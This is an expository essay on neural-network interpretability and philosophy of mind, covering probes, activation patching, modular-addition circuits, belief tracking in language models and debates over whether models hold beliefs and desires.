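Researchers can look for a state by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts some fact from a network's activations. Suppose they record the activations on a thousand film reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. If the same weighted sum also separates new reviews, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it.

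Suppose the engineer wires a lamp to the drinks machine's lever, so that the lamp lights up whenever the machine is in S2. The lamp predicts what the next nickel will buy as well as the lever does, but unscrewing it doesn't change what the nickel buys. Similarly, a probe that finds a feature which only tracks the cause of a network's behaviour will be just as accurate as one that finds the cause.

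*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a language model that refuses harmful requests. Even if a probe can predict refusals from the activations at one layer, an earlier layer may cause both the activations and the refusals, just as low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. To rule this out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model refuses more or less often. The paper cites work in which a probe was highly accurate, but pushing the activations in the direction it had found did not reliably change what the model did.

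### Swapping a state between two inputs

A theory of a network is usually a simpler algorithm with its own intermediate steps. Researchers were already proposing such theories in the early 1990s. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, they sorted a network's activations into a few states and described the network as moving from one state to another with each word it read. The four rules for the drinks machine describe it in the same way.

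Causal abstraction is a criterion for when such a theory is right. Researchers match each step of the algorithm with some part of the network's activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a step always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching activations. They test this with an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. They run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from the second run into the first, and see what the first run now produces.

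A network that adds three numbers outputs 6 for the input 1, 2, 3 and 16 for the input 4, 5, 7. A researcher thinks that certain activations hold the sum of the first two numbers, so she copies them from the second run into the first. If she is right, and the network uses these activations to compute its output, it should now output 12, the sum of 4, 5 and 3.

| What the activations hold | Answer after the swap |
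|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| The finished answer | 16 |
| Something the network doesn't use | 6 |

Only the first result supports her theory. Deleting the activations would have been a weaker test, because it would probably have spoiled the answer in each of the first three cases. Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps where the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

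A swap is a testing intervention in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense only if the copied activations carry no other information that affects the answer. Activations form a long list of numbers that can carry many kinds of information at once, so researchers often try to swap only a small part of the list.

### Addition modulo 113

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives what became a standard example of a complete explanation of a network. The network is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and it adds two numbers modulo 113. This means it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so for 100 and 50 the answer is 37. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on all the others. After about 10,000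 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns each number into a rotation, as a clock face does with hours. It adds the two rotations and then, for each possible answer c, rotates back by c to see whether it returns to the start. It does this at several speeds of rotation, or frequencies. Leaving out the weight that the network gives each frequency, the score for an answer c is

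Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over the frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50 and c = 37, a + b − c is exactly 113. Every rotation is then a whole number of turns, every cosine is 1, and the score is 5. For the wrong answer 45, frequency 14 alone gives 0.998, so it can hardly tell 45 from 37. But the other four frequencies bring the total for 45 down to about 1.4.

Some of the evidence comes from inspecting the network. The five cosines account for 95 per cent of the variation in its output scores, and 433 of its 512 neurons respond mainly to a single frequency. Stronger evidence comes from ablation, which means removing part of a network and measuring the effect. Nanda and colleagues used a measure of error that is 0 for perfect confidence in the right answer and about 4.73 for guessing evenly among 113 answers. The intact network's error was 0.00000024. Removing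 the ten directions in the activations that carry the five frequencies raised the error to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. When they instead removed every other frequency from the output scores, the error was 70 per cent lower than the intact network's.

The explanation also had excess content, because it accounted for the network's sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would have done at each point in training using only the five frequencies. This performance started to improve after about 1,400 passes through the data, when the network's actual results on new pairs were still poor. Those results improved only after about 9,400 passes, as training removed what the network had memorised. The method of rotation therefore developed gradually, long before anyone could have noticed it in the network's answers.

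### One algorithm or two?

The ablations show that the network depends on five frequencies, but they are weaker evidence about how it combines the two rotations. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found what they took to be two methods. The networks differed in their attention, the part of a transformer that lets the calculation for one token draw on other tokens. In one network, how much each token drew on the others depended on the input, as is usual, while in the other it was constant.

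Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with ordinary attention adds angles, a method they call the Clock. The one with constant attention takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle, a method they call the Pizza because the midpoints lie inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 4 and 6 is towards 5, and the midpoint between 10 and 12 is in the opposite direction, towards 11. Both pairs add up to 10 on the clock, and so does every other pair whose midpoint lies on the line from 5 to 11. A network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on.

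Unlike the Clock, this method has trouble with pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the midpoints of nearly opposite pairs lie close to the centre, where the lines are hard to tell apart. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| for frequency k, so the score for the correct answer should depend on a − b under the Pizza method but not under the Clock.

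Zhong and colleagues tested this by leaving the constant-attention network with one frequency at a time. The Pizza formula then accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its output scores, and the Clock formula for 75 per cent. The network got 32.8 per cent of its answers right with a single frequency and 91.4 per cent with three, because a pair of inputs that is nearly opposite at one frequency usually isn't at another. The network with ordinary attention got every answer right with three frequencies. Someone who saw only the complete networks' answers could not have known that the two networks differed.

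Later work disputes whether they differed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the numbers entering the first layer of neurons in two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, these numbers form the same flat disc, which is what midpoints would produce. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". The matching discs are strong evidence against a difference at that layer. But Zhong and colleagues also found that one network's scores depended much more on a − b than the other's, and any theory that both networks use the same method has to explain that too.

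McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the networks more abstractly. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of nearly tied candidates, and the correct answer is the one in every group. For 100 + 50 modulo 113, frequency 14 leaves 29, 37 and 45 nearly tied, and the other frequencies single out 37. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza would be two ways of carrying out one algorithm. The account also predicts that the number of frequencies grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found that it does.

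Whether the networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how much detail the question requires. The abstract account explains why a few frequencies are enough. To explain why a network has low confidence on particular pairs, we also need to know how it combines the two numbers. All these papers describe the networks as placing numbers on circles, so that is the most secure part of the 2023 explanation.

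Researchers can also miss an algorithm by looking for the wrong variables. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds only a few frequencies once each number is written as a power of a fixed number. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers only requires adding the exponents, which the network can do on a circle.

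### Tracking what characters believe

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, applied interchange interventions to much larger networks, including Meta's Llama-3-70B. They gave the models short stories about two characters who can't see each other's actions. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If we ask what Carla believes the cup contains, the right answer is "coffee", but if we ask what Bob believes it contains, the right answer is "unknown".

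In the proposed algorithm, the model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind, and stores the marks for Carla and the cup together with the mark for coffee. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their marks to find the mark "second drink", then uses that mark to find the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback, because the model retrieves something it stored at an earlier token.

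To test the last step, they used a second story with the order reversed and different drinks. In it, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The question is the same, but the answer is now "tea". They copied the activations at the last token from the second story's run into the first story's run. If those activations already held the answer, the model should output "tea". If they held only the mark "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the *original* story and output "beer", which is the correct answer for neither story.

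Prakash and colleagues found both results, at different layers. When they copied activations from any layer between 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer". When they copied them from layers after 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 test cases. The model therefore seems to hold a mark for the drink at the earlier layers and to replace it with the word between layers 52 and 56. It's hard to see how else a swap could produce "beer", since the second story doesn't mention beer and nothing in the first would lead the model to choose it.

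Another experiment used stories in which one character can see the other. Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model puts matching marks on the sentence about who sees whom and on the question. Between layers 24 and 31, swapping the activations for only that sentence, or for only the question and answer, had no effect. Swapping both together changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. We should expect this result if the model uses the information only when the two marks match. The states also interact as Fodor required, because the effect of one depends on the other.

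The theory has been tested on a narrow range of stories, most of them from one template. The tests used only cases that the model had answered correctly, so the theory explains how the model succeeds but not why it sometimes fails. With only two drinks, we also can't tell whether a mark means "first" or "not the second". Stories with three characters would distinguish these possibilities. Prakash and colleagues report evidence of the same mechanism in a different set of stories and in two other models, which makes it less likely that the mechanism depends on the wording of the original stories. These results don't settle whether the model itself has beliefs.

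### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The same answer could come from two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or from a direct association between Dallas and Austin learned from the training data.

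Lindsey and colleagues rewrote the model's activations in terms of features, which are patterns that are active for only a few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable idea. They then traced how the features affected one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and those for the Canadian province of British Columbia produced "Victoria".

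This is close to the structure Fodor found in Hermia's reasoning, where each step's conclusion is the premise of the next. The step from a state to its capital also works for states not mentioned in the sentence. A list of cities and capitals would give no reason to expect this.

The swap alone might show only that the model can use a California state if someone supplies one, not that it had been using a Texas state. The trace partly resolves this doubt, because it shows the Texas features contributing to "Austin" before anyone intervened. But it also shows a direct path from Dallas to "Austin" beside the path through Texas, so the two-step explanation is true but incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues also worked with a simplified copy of the model, which doesn't capture everything the original does. They said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts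 they tried.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, and researchers tend to assume that each behaviour has only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks so small that they could check every possibility. One of the networks computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. This network has two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output.

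A network can compute the XOR of two inputs in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues looked for such explanations in two ways.

The first search found 85 parts of the network that give the right answers when run alone. On average, there were about 536 ways to interpret each part's neurons as logical steps such as "and" and "or", which makes 45,543 explanations in all. The second search started from two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one of them passes every interchange intervention, with at least one place for each algorithm.

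The first result is less damaging than it sounds. A part that can do the task alone need not be what the whole network relies on, and researchers can often check this by disabling only that part. If disabling either of two parts alone makes no difference but disabling both does, the network has a backup. The second result is more serious because those explanations had already passed a test based on interventions.

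The tiny task may make the problem worse, since there are only four combinations of inputs to swap between. In the example with three numbers, the rival theories gave different answers because there were many more inputs. Méloux and colleagues also found that networks trained on several tasks at once, up to about four, allowed fewer explanations. But when they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the typical number of explanations from the first search rose from 38 to 910,000. In a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Nobody has shown that the problem is this bad in large language models, but Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who thinks it is less severe there should explain why.

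Choosing the smallest circuit would not solve the problem, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an algorithm. We could accept several explanations if each lets us predict and control the network. That would be enough for an engineer who wants to change an answer, but not for someone who wants to know which steps the network goes through, since the explanations differ on those steps.

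### Mappings that make any algorithm fit

In causal abstraction, researchers match the steps of an algorithm with a network's activations. The definition doesn't limit how complicated the matching can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched with any algorithm that gives the same answers.

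One of the assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations. Roughly, this means that a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input from the activations and then assign whatever value the algorithm would have at that step. The mapping therefore performs the computation that the theory attributes to the network. Block's bucket of water matched its device for the same reason.

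Sutter and colleagues show that this also happens in practice. They used a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". With a complicated enough mapping, the proposed algorithm passed 100 per cent of the interchange interventions, even in models that couldn't do the task because their parameters were still random.

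Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings, which use weighted sums of the activations. But networks may store some information that no weighted sum can recover. Researchers could therefore miss a real state if they limit the mappings strictly, or report one that doesn't exist if they limit them loosely. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a strict limit and a loose one.

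The result matters less for some explanations than for others. In many of their experiments, Prakash and colleagues copied whole lists of activations from one run to another, so no complicated mapping could have produced the answer "beer". Researchers who need a complicated mapping can try the same kind on an untrained network. If it succeeds there too, its success with the trained network is no evidence for the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler mappings were enough as training went on, which suggests that a mapping's simplicity is evidence that the network has learned something like the algorithm.

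### Do the explanations hold on new inputs?

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often make causal claims that "outrun the evidence". They compare what people tend to conclude from three common methods with what those methods support.

| Method | Common conclusion | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting activations as a small number of active features | These features are the model's own concepts | The features reproduce the activations, but other sets of features might too |
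| Describing a feature in words | The feature stands for the concept described | The description predicts when the feature is active |
| Removing a circuit | This circuit is what produces the behaviour | Removing it changes the behaviour on the prompts tested |

They are right to complain about descriptions, since in work they cite, descriptions scored highly even for features of random networks. The evidence from the Dallas example is better because the label "California" also predicted what happened when the researchers put the feature into another sentence.

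Joshi and colleagues also think that many claims about what a model would have done with a particular prompt are hard to verify. But researchers can run a network again on exactly the same prompt with one thing changed, whereas a doctor can't both give and withhold a drug from the same patient on the same day. The harder problem is knowing what the researchers have changed. For example, if favourable reviews in the data are always about comedies, no experiment on those reviews can separate a state for "favourable" from a state for "comedy". Researchers need reviews that are either favourable or about a comedy, but not both.

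An explanation that fits one set of inputs may therefore fail on another, as several papers from 2026 report. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), the circuits that existing methods find in image and language models don't carry over to inputs of a different kind from those used to find them. It proposes a method that guarantees a degree of robustness, and reports that the resulting circuits were up to 56 per cent more accurate on such inputs and used up to 41 per cent fewer neurons. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that small changes to the inputs can stop a circuit from behaving like the whole network, and aims to find circuits that provably match the network over a continuous range of inputs.

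The usual way of scoring circuits may add to the problem. Researchers often disable everything outside a circuit and prefer the circuit whose outputs stay closest to those of the full network. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) finds that this score can favour the worse of two circuits, as judged by how well they do the task on held-out inputs. In one group of comparisons where the score got the order wrong, the search had already found the better circuit, but choosing by the score lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

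An explanation that fails on new inputs can still be correct within a narrow range, because a network may use different circuits for different kinds of input. For the network that does addition modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues could check the whole range, since there are only 12,769 possible inputs. Nobody can check every input to a language model, so accounts of its circuits are more like generalisations in biology, which researchers have to test case by case.

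### What should an explanation match?

Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation of a neural network's behaviour has to describe its internal workings. In 2022 Stefan Buijsman applied Hitchcock and Woodward's account of explanation to AI. He holds that an explanation of a network's output needs a generalisation that shows how the output would have differed in other cases. In his view, one explanation is deeper than another if its generalisation uses more abstract variables, covers a wider range of cases or is more accurate.

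An explanation can meet this standard without mentioning activations. Suppose a bank's network rejects an applicant who earns £28,000 a year, but would have accepted her, and anyone else with her record, at £30,000 or more. That generalisation identifies what her rejection depended on, and it is more useful to her than a list of neurons.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a different standard for mechanistic interpretability. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer, for a given range of inputs. They also require explanations to be causal and falsifiable. The rule about income would be behaviourally faithful if it predicted every decision, but it has no intermediate steps to compare with the network's activations.

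The two standards differ on networks that add modulo 59. Someone who wants to know what answer the network would have given for other numbers needs only the rule for modular addition. This rule rates very highly on Buijsman's standard because it is abstract, perfectly accurate and covers every input. But the researchers wanted to explain how the network follows the rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard excludes the rule as an answer to that question and gives a reason to care whether the network adds angles or takes midpoints. Buijsman could get the same result by asking what the network would do if someone changed its activations, since his standard doesn't specify which variables an explanation should be about.

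Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard also has difficulties. An explanation's steps could match the activations on every ordinary input and still describe activity that the network doesn't use, so the standard relies heavily on its requirement that explanations be causal to rule this out. Deciding whether a step matches some activations also requires a mapping between them, and Sutter and colleagues showed how easily a mapping can be made to fit. Finally, a complete copy of the network would match it perfectly but explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require an explanation to compress what the network does in a way that helps people understand it. They add that being short isn't enough, because a compressed computer file is no easier to understand than the original.

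They also argue that each network has a single ideal explanation for researchers to aim at. The results of Méloux and colleagues don't refute this, because one true account could exist even if current tests can't identify it. But the results make it harder to know when someone has found that account. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) keeps the distinction between the two kinds of faithfulness but treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, which seems more realistic for large models. The two-step explanation of "Austin" could then be mostly faithful, although it leaves out the direct path from Dallas.

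Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a network explains only that network. Researchers might one day use interchange interventions to show that Centaur predicts people's choices by counting ratings and giving extra weight to the best expert. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns against treating such a finding as a discovery about the outside world. The finding would give psychologists a hypothesis about how people choose, which they would still have to test on people.

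## Do beliefs and desires explain what language models do?

Prakash and colleagues worked out how a language model tracks what Bob and Carla believe. Whether the model itself believes anything is a separate question. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we explain this by saying that it believes the tower is in Paris. If the answer is our only evidence for the belief, we have just restated the answer, as in Molière's joke about opium. The belief explains more if it also accounts for other outputs, such as the flight the model recommends to a tourist who wants to climb the tower.

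Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how researchers altered a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as we would expect if its belief had changed. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who thought the tower was in Rome could give the travel advice and complete the sentence. Attributing the belief to the model therefore gives one correct prediction and one wrong one, so it matters how often such predictions succeed.

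### One number, sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this systematically with nine models. They asked whether a single number, standing for how strongly a model believes something, could predict its answers to many different questions. They gave each model 500 cases of each of three kinds:

- the profile of a patient from a US health survey, who may have chronic kidney disease
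- the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves
- the description of a survey experiment in social science, whose average result may have been higher under condition A than under condition B

They asked sixteen questions about every case, each in its own prompt. For a patient, the questions were as follows.

| Question | Versions |
|---|---|
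| How likely is it that the patient has the disease? (answer with a number, one of five ranges, or one of five phrases) | 3 |
| Should the patient be screened? | 1 |
| Should the patient be screened, if the rule is to screen when the probability is at least t? | 4 |
| Should the patient be screened, if missing a sick patient costs r times as much as screening a healthy one? | 4 |
| Would you recommend a bet that gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise? | 4 |

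The last three rows present the same decision in different ways. If the patient has the disease with probability p, the bet gains rp − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is more than 1/(r + 1). With r = 4, this threshold is 20 per cent, the same as for the costs in the row above. Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. A model that puts the risk at 15 per cent should accept the bet when r is 9 and decline it when r is 4, and its screening decisions should change at the same point.

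Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model has a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, about each case. They treated the probability that the model reports as a noisy measurement of z. In the version of their theory that covers all three ways of presenting the decision, the probability P that the model screens the patient or accepts the bet is given by

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β[ln(z/(1 − z)) − ln(τ/(1 − τ))]

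where τ is the threshold, β measures how sharply the choice depends on the belief, and α allows for a general leaning towards yes or no. Suppose α is 0 and z is 0.15. If β is 3, the model says yes with probability 0.80 at a threshold of 10 per cent and 0.26 at a threshold of 20 per cent. If β is 20, it almost always says yes at the lower threshold and almost never at the higher one. In their main analysis, Smolin and Wilder left out τ and gave each decision its own α and β.

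They estimated these parameters from some of the cases. For cases they had set aside, they inferred z from some of a model's answers and predicted the others. They scored the predictions mainly by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, whether they predicted decisions from reported probabilities or the other way round, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Using two numbers for each case instead of one made no detectable improvement.

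Smolin and Wilder then made the test harder. They estimated the parameters from two ways of presenting the decision and predicted choices in the third, or from two kinds of case and predicted choices about the third. They also did both at once, for example using choices about screening patients and eliminating Werewolf players to predict bets on experiments. For the most capable models, the concordance stayed close to 1, and the predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions became much less accurate. The rule that connects belief with choice did carry over to the new cases, although the observer still inferred z from some of the model's answers about each of them.

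The weaker models also chose differently in equivalent decisions. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to screen a patient, even with equivalent stakes. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best of them, the reported probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive success that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other answers.

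They conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, but not necessarily "early" ones. Their data support a contrast between more and less capable models rather than between later and earlier ones, since they ranked the models by a published index of capability, not by age, and three of the nine are different sizes of one model, Gemma 3. They also kept only the cases in which they could read all sixteen answers, which left just 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the weaker models.

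### What the number stands for

Each of the sixteen prompts starts a new run of the model, and nothing passes from one run to another. So z describes what a model with given parameters tends to infer from a given text, rather than a lasting state like the lever's position in the drinks machine.

The fact that one number fits a model's answers well is also weak evidence that they have one cause, as the dispute about general intelligence showed. A model might follow a separate rule for each type of question. For example, it might follow one rule to call the disease likely in old people with diabetes, and another to recommend betting that such patients have the disease. Because all prompts about a given patient contain the same profile, its answers would rise and fall together without any shared degree of belief. But separate rules would give us no reason to expect the model's choices about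 screening to predict the payoff at which it starts to accept bets. The tests on new ways of presenting the decision are therefore better evidence for a shared degree of belief than the correlations.

These tests also give the theory some counterfactual robustness. Smolin and Wilder set the threshold, which is a variable in the formula, so changing it from 10 to 20 per cent is a testing intervention. They did not set z in the main experiment, which compared patients who already differed from one another.

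Another experiment came closer to an intervention on z. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Reports and decisions also usually predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning, as we would expect if the reasoning changes a belief that affects both. But the reasoning may also contain a recommendation or set a cautious tone, so it can affect a decision without changing z.

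The formula combines belief with payoff, much as Hermia's theory combined Demetrius's beliefs with his desires. But Hermia had to infer what Demetrius wanted, whereas Smolin and Wilder wrote the payoffs into the prompt. Their result therefore supports attributing degrees of belief to the models, but it is hardly evidence about desires. It also doesn't show how the models are structured, since any arrangement of parts that gave the same answers would have passed. Smolin and Wilder accept this limit and suggest that a precise description of the behaviour can help other researchers look for the mechanisms behind it.

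### Representations and actions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) first ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world. They test this against several philosophical theories, which together require that the states carry information, cause behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. The requirements about causes and reasoning come from Fodor. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five requirements to a significant degree.

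Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it learned to predict legal moves. Probes used its activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited the activations so that the probes indicated a different board, the model's predictions changed to match the new board, even when no legal game could have produced it.

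The editing is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the board, rather than merely carrying information from which a probe can work out the position. But other researchers have suggested that it derives its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few principles of the game. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that this would make its behaviour less like reasoning. Othello-GPT also shows no sign of wanting to win, since it learned only which moves are legal. A belief in the full sense has to combine with desires to produce action, so a representation of the board is not yet a belief in that sense.

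For this reason, Goldstein and Levinstein also ask whether models have stable dispositions to act. The best evidence comes from coding agents, language models that can run programs and edit files. A coding agent can plan a task in steps, run tests and try something else when a step fails. It seems natural to say that the agent believes a file contains an error and wants to correct it. However, the user sets the goal, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and training and instructions may influence their behavior in conflicting ways.

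Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is instability, because small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, so an agent playing chess in one conversation needn't care about the poem the same model wrote in another. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with pieces of reasoning partly supports this, since some of what looked like a model's belief belonged to a particular run. The second is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the outputs. This reply risks explaining nothing, because we can describe almost any answer as an attempt to please. It would help only if researchers could first find out what pleases a particular user and then predict the answer.

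Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence for internal representations is strong, but the evidence about beliefs and desires is inconclusive. They expect representationalists to find the question easier to answer than people who judge belief by behavior, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

### A log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers proposes using this access to record a model's propositional attitudes, a project he calls propositional interpretability. Ideally, it would produce a thought log, a list of the model's attitudes as they change. For a model playing chess, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgment with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

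A list of active concepts would not be enough to identify a model's beliefs and desires. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition would not be enough either, since the model could have it as a goal, believe it is already true, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers reviews existing methods and finds an obstacle for each.

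| Method | What it can reveal | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Locating and altering a fact, as with the Eiffel Tower | Which layers matter for one particular answer | It handles one fact at a time, and the change fails to reach some related answers |
| Training a probe | Whether the activations carry a chosen proposition | Researchers must already know when the proposition is true, and have no obvious way to probe for goals |
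| Rewriting the activations as a few active features | Many concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge | The features usually don't show how concepts combine into propositions |
| Reading the reasoning that the model writes out | Whole propositions, sometimes with goals | The written reasoning is often inaccurate or incomplete as a record of what produced the answer |

Researchers have made some progress on combining concepts. Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained separate probes for names and countries, and another to detect which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can decode from the activations, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. But the method works only for the kinds of proposition the researchers chose beforehand.

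Other obstacles would remain even with better methods. Anyone who believes that Greg lives in Italy arguably also believes that he lives in Italy or France, in Italy or Peru, and so on, so a complete log of beliefs would never end. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at a given moment. An attitude's content may also depend on the model's surroundings. On a popular view in philosophy, a thought is about water only if it has the right connection to actual water, and researchers could not discover that connection from activations alone.

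Some critics object that we could predict everything a model does from a description of its computations, so we don't need to mention its beliefs. Chalmers agrees that such a description might give better predictions. But he thinks it would be too complicated for people to follow, would not give the model's reasons, and would miss generalisations that cover many different computations. This is the same argument as the one for less detailed explanations, and it succeeds only if the generalisations about belief are true of models.

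Chalmers expects at least one principle about beliefs and desires to be true, namely that a system does what it believes will bring about what it wants. He thinks this is part of what it means to have beliefs and desires. If so, a single action can't test the principle. Suppose a model tells a tourist to fly to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower. It may want to help and believe the tower is in Rome, or it may want to mislead and believe the tower is in Paris. To explain the advice, we need evidence about the model's belief that doesn't depend on assumptions about its goal.

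### Why the mechanisms need behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that researchers can get this evidence by looking inside models alone. In an example they borrow from neuroscience, some fish produce a weak electric field and use it to find objects in the dark. Physiologists had studied the fish's responses using electrical signals that affected the whole body. Scientists learned that prey produce signals over a much smaller area only by observing the fish hunt. When they used similarly localized signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

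Friedman and Duede think that research on belief in models could go wrong in the same way. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may have found what experts widely believe, since in most collections of sentences that is nearly the same as what is true. Even a perfect probe for truth, they suggest, might have found acceptance rather than belief. Acceptance is a notion from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, but not when she decides whether to lend him money.

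Belief should change with the evidence but not with the practical stakes, whereas acceptance can change with the stakes. Smolin and Wilder's experiment separates the two better than a probe would, because it kept the evidence about each patient fixed and varied the payoffs. One value of z predicted the strongest models' choices across all the payoffs, which favours belief over acceptance, although nothing real depended on the points in the bets. The weaker models are harder to classify, because their reluctance to bet might reflect either acceptance or risk aversion.

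Friedman and Duede recommend studying models across varied conversations by changing the instructions, the tools and how much of the earlier conversation the model receives. Their argument supports using behaviour to decide what to look for inside a model, as the biologists did with the fish. They sometimes write as if studying behaviour could replace the search for internal attitudes, but behaviour alone could not have shown that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, because a long enough list of rules might have given the same moves.

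### Beliefs that demand less

This search matters less if belief depends little on a system's internal workings. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which depend on how a system works, from "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which depend on it much less. He uses "deep" to describe concepts rather than theories. His view of belief is close to Schwitzgebel's.

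Shevlin uses the distinction against a common argument that language models can't believe anything because they only predict the next word. An engineer could describe every spring and lever in a drinks machine without mentioning S2, but this wouldn't show that the machine has no such state. Similarly, an account of how a model calculates the next word doesn't by itself rule out beliefs. Shevlin suggests treating language models as "minimal cognitive agents", with limited states like beliefs and desires that come in degrees.

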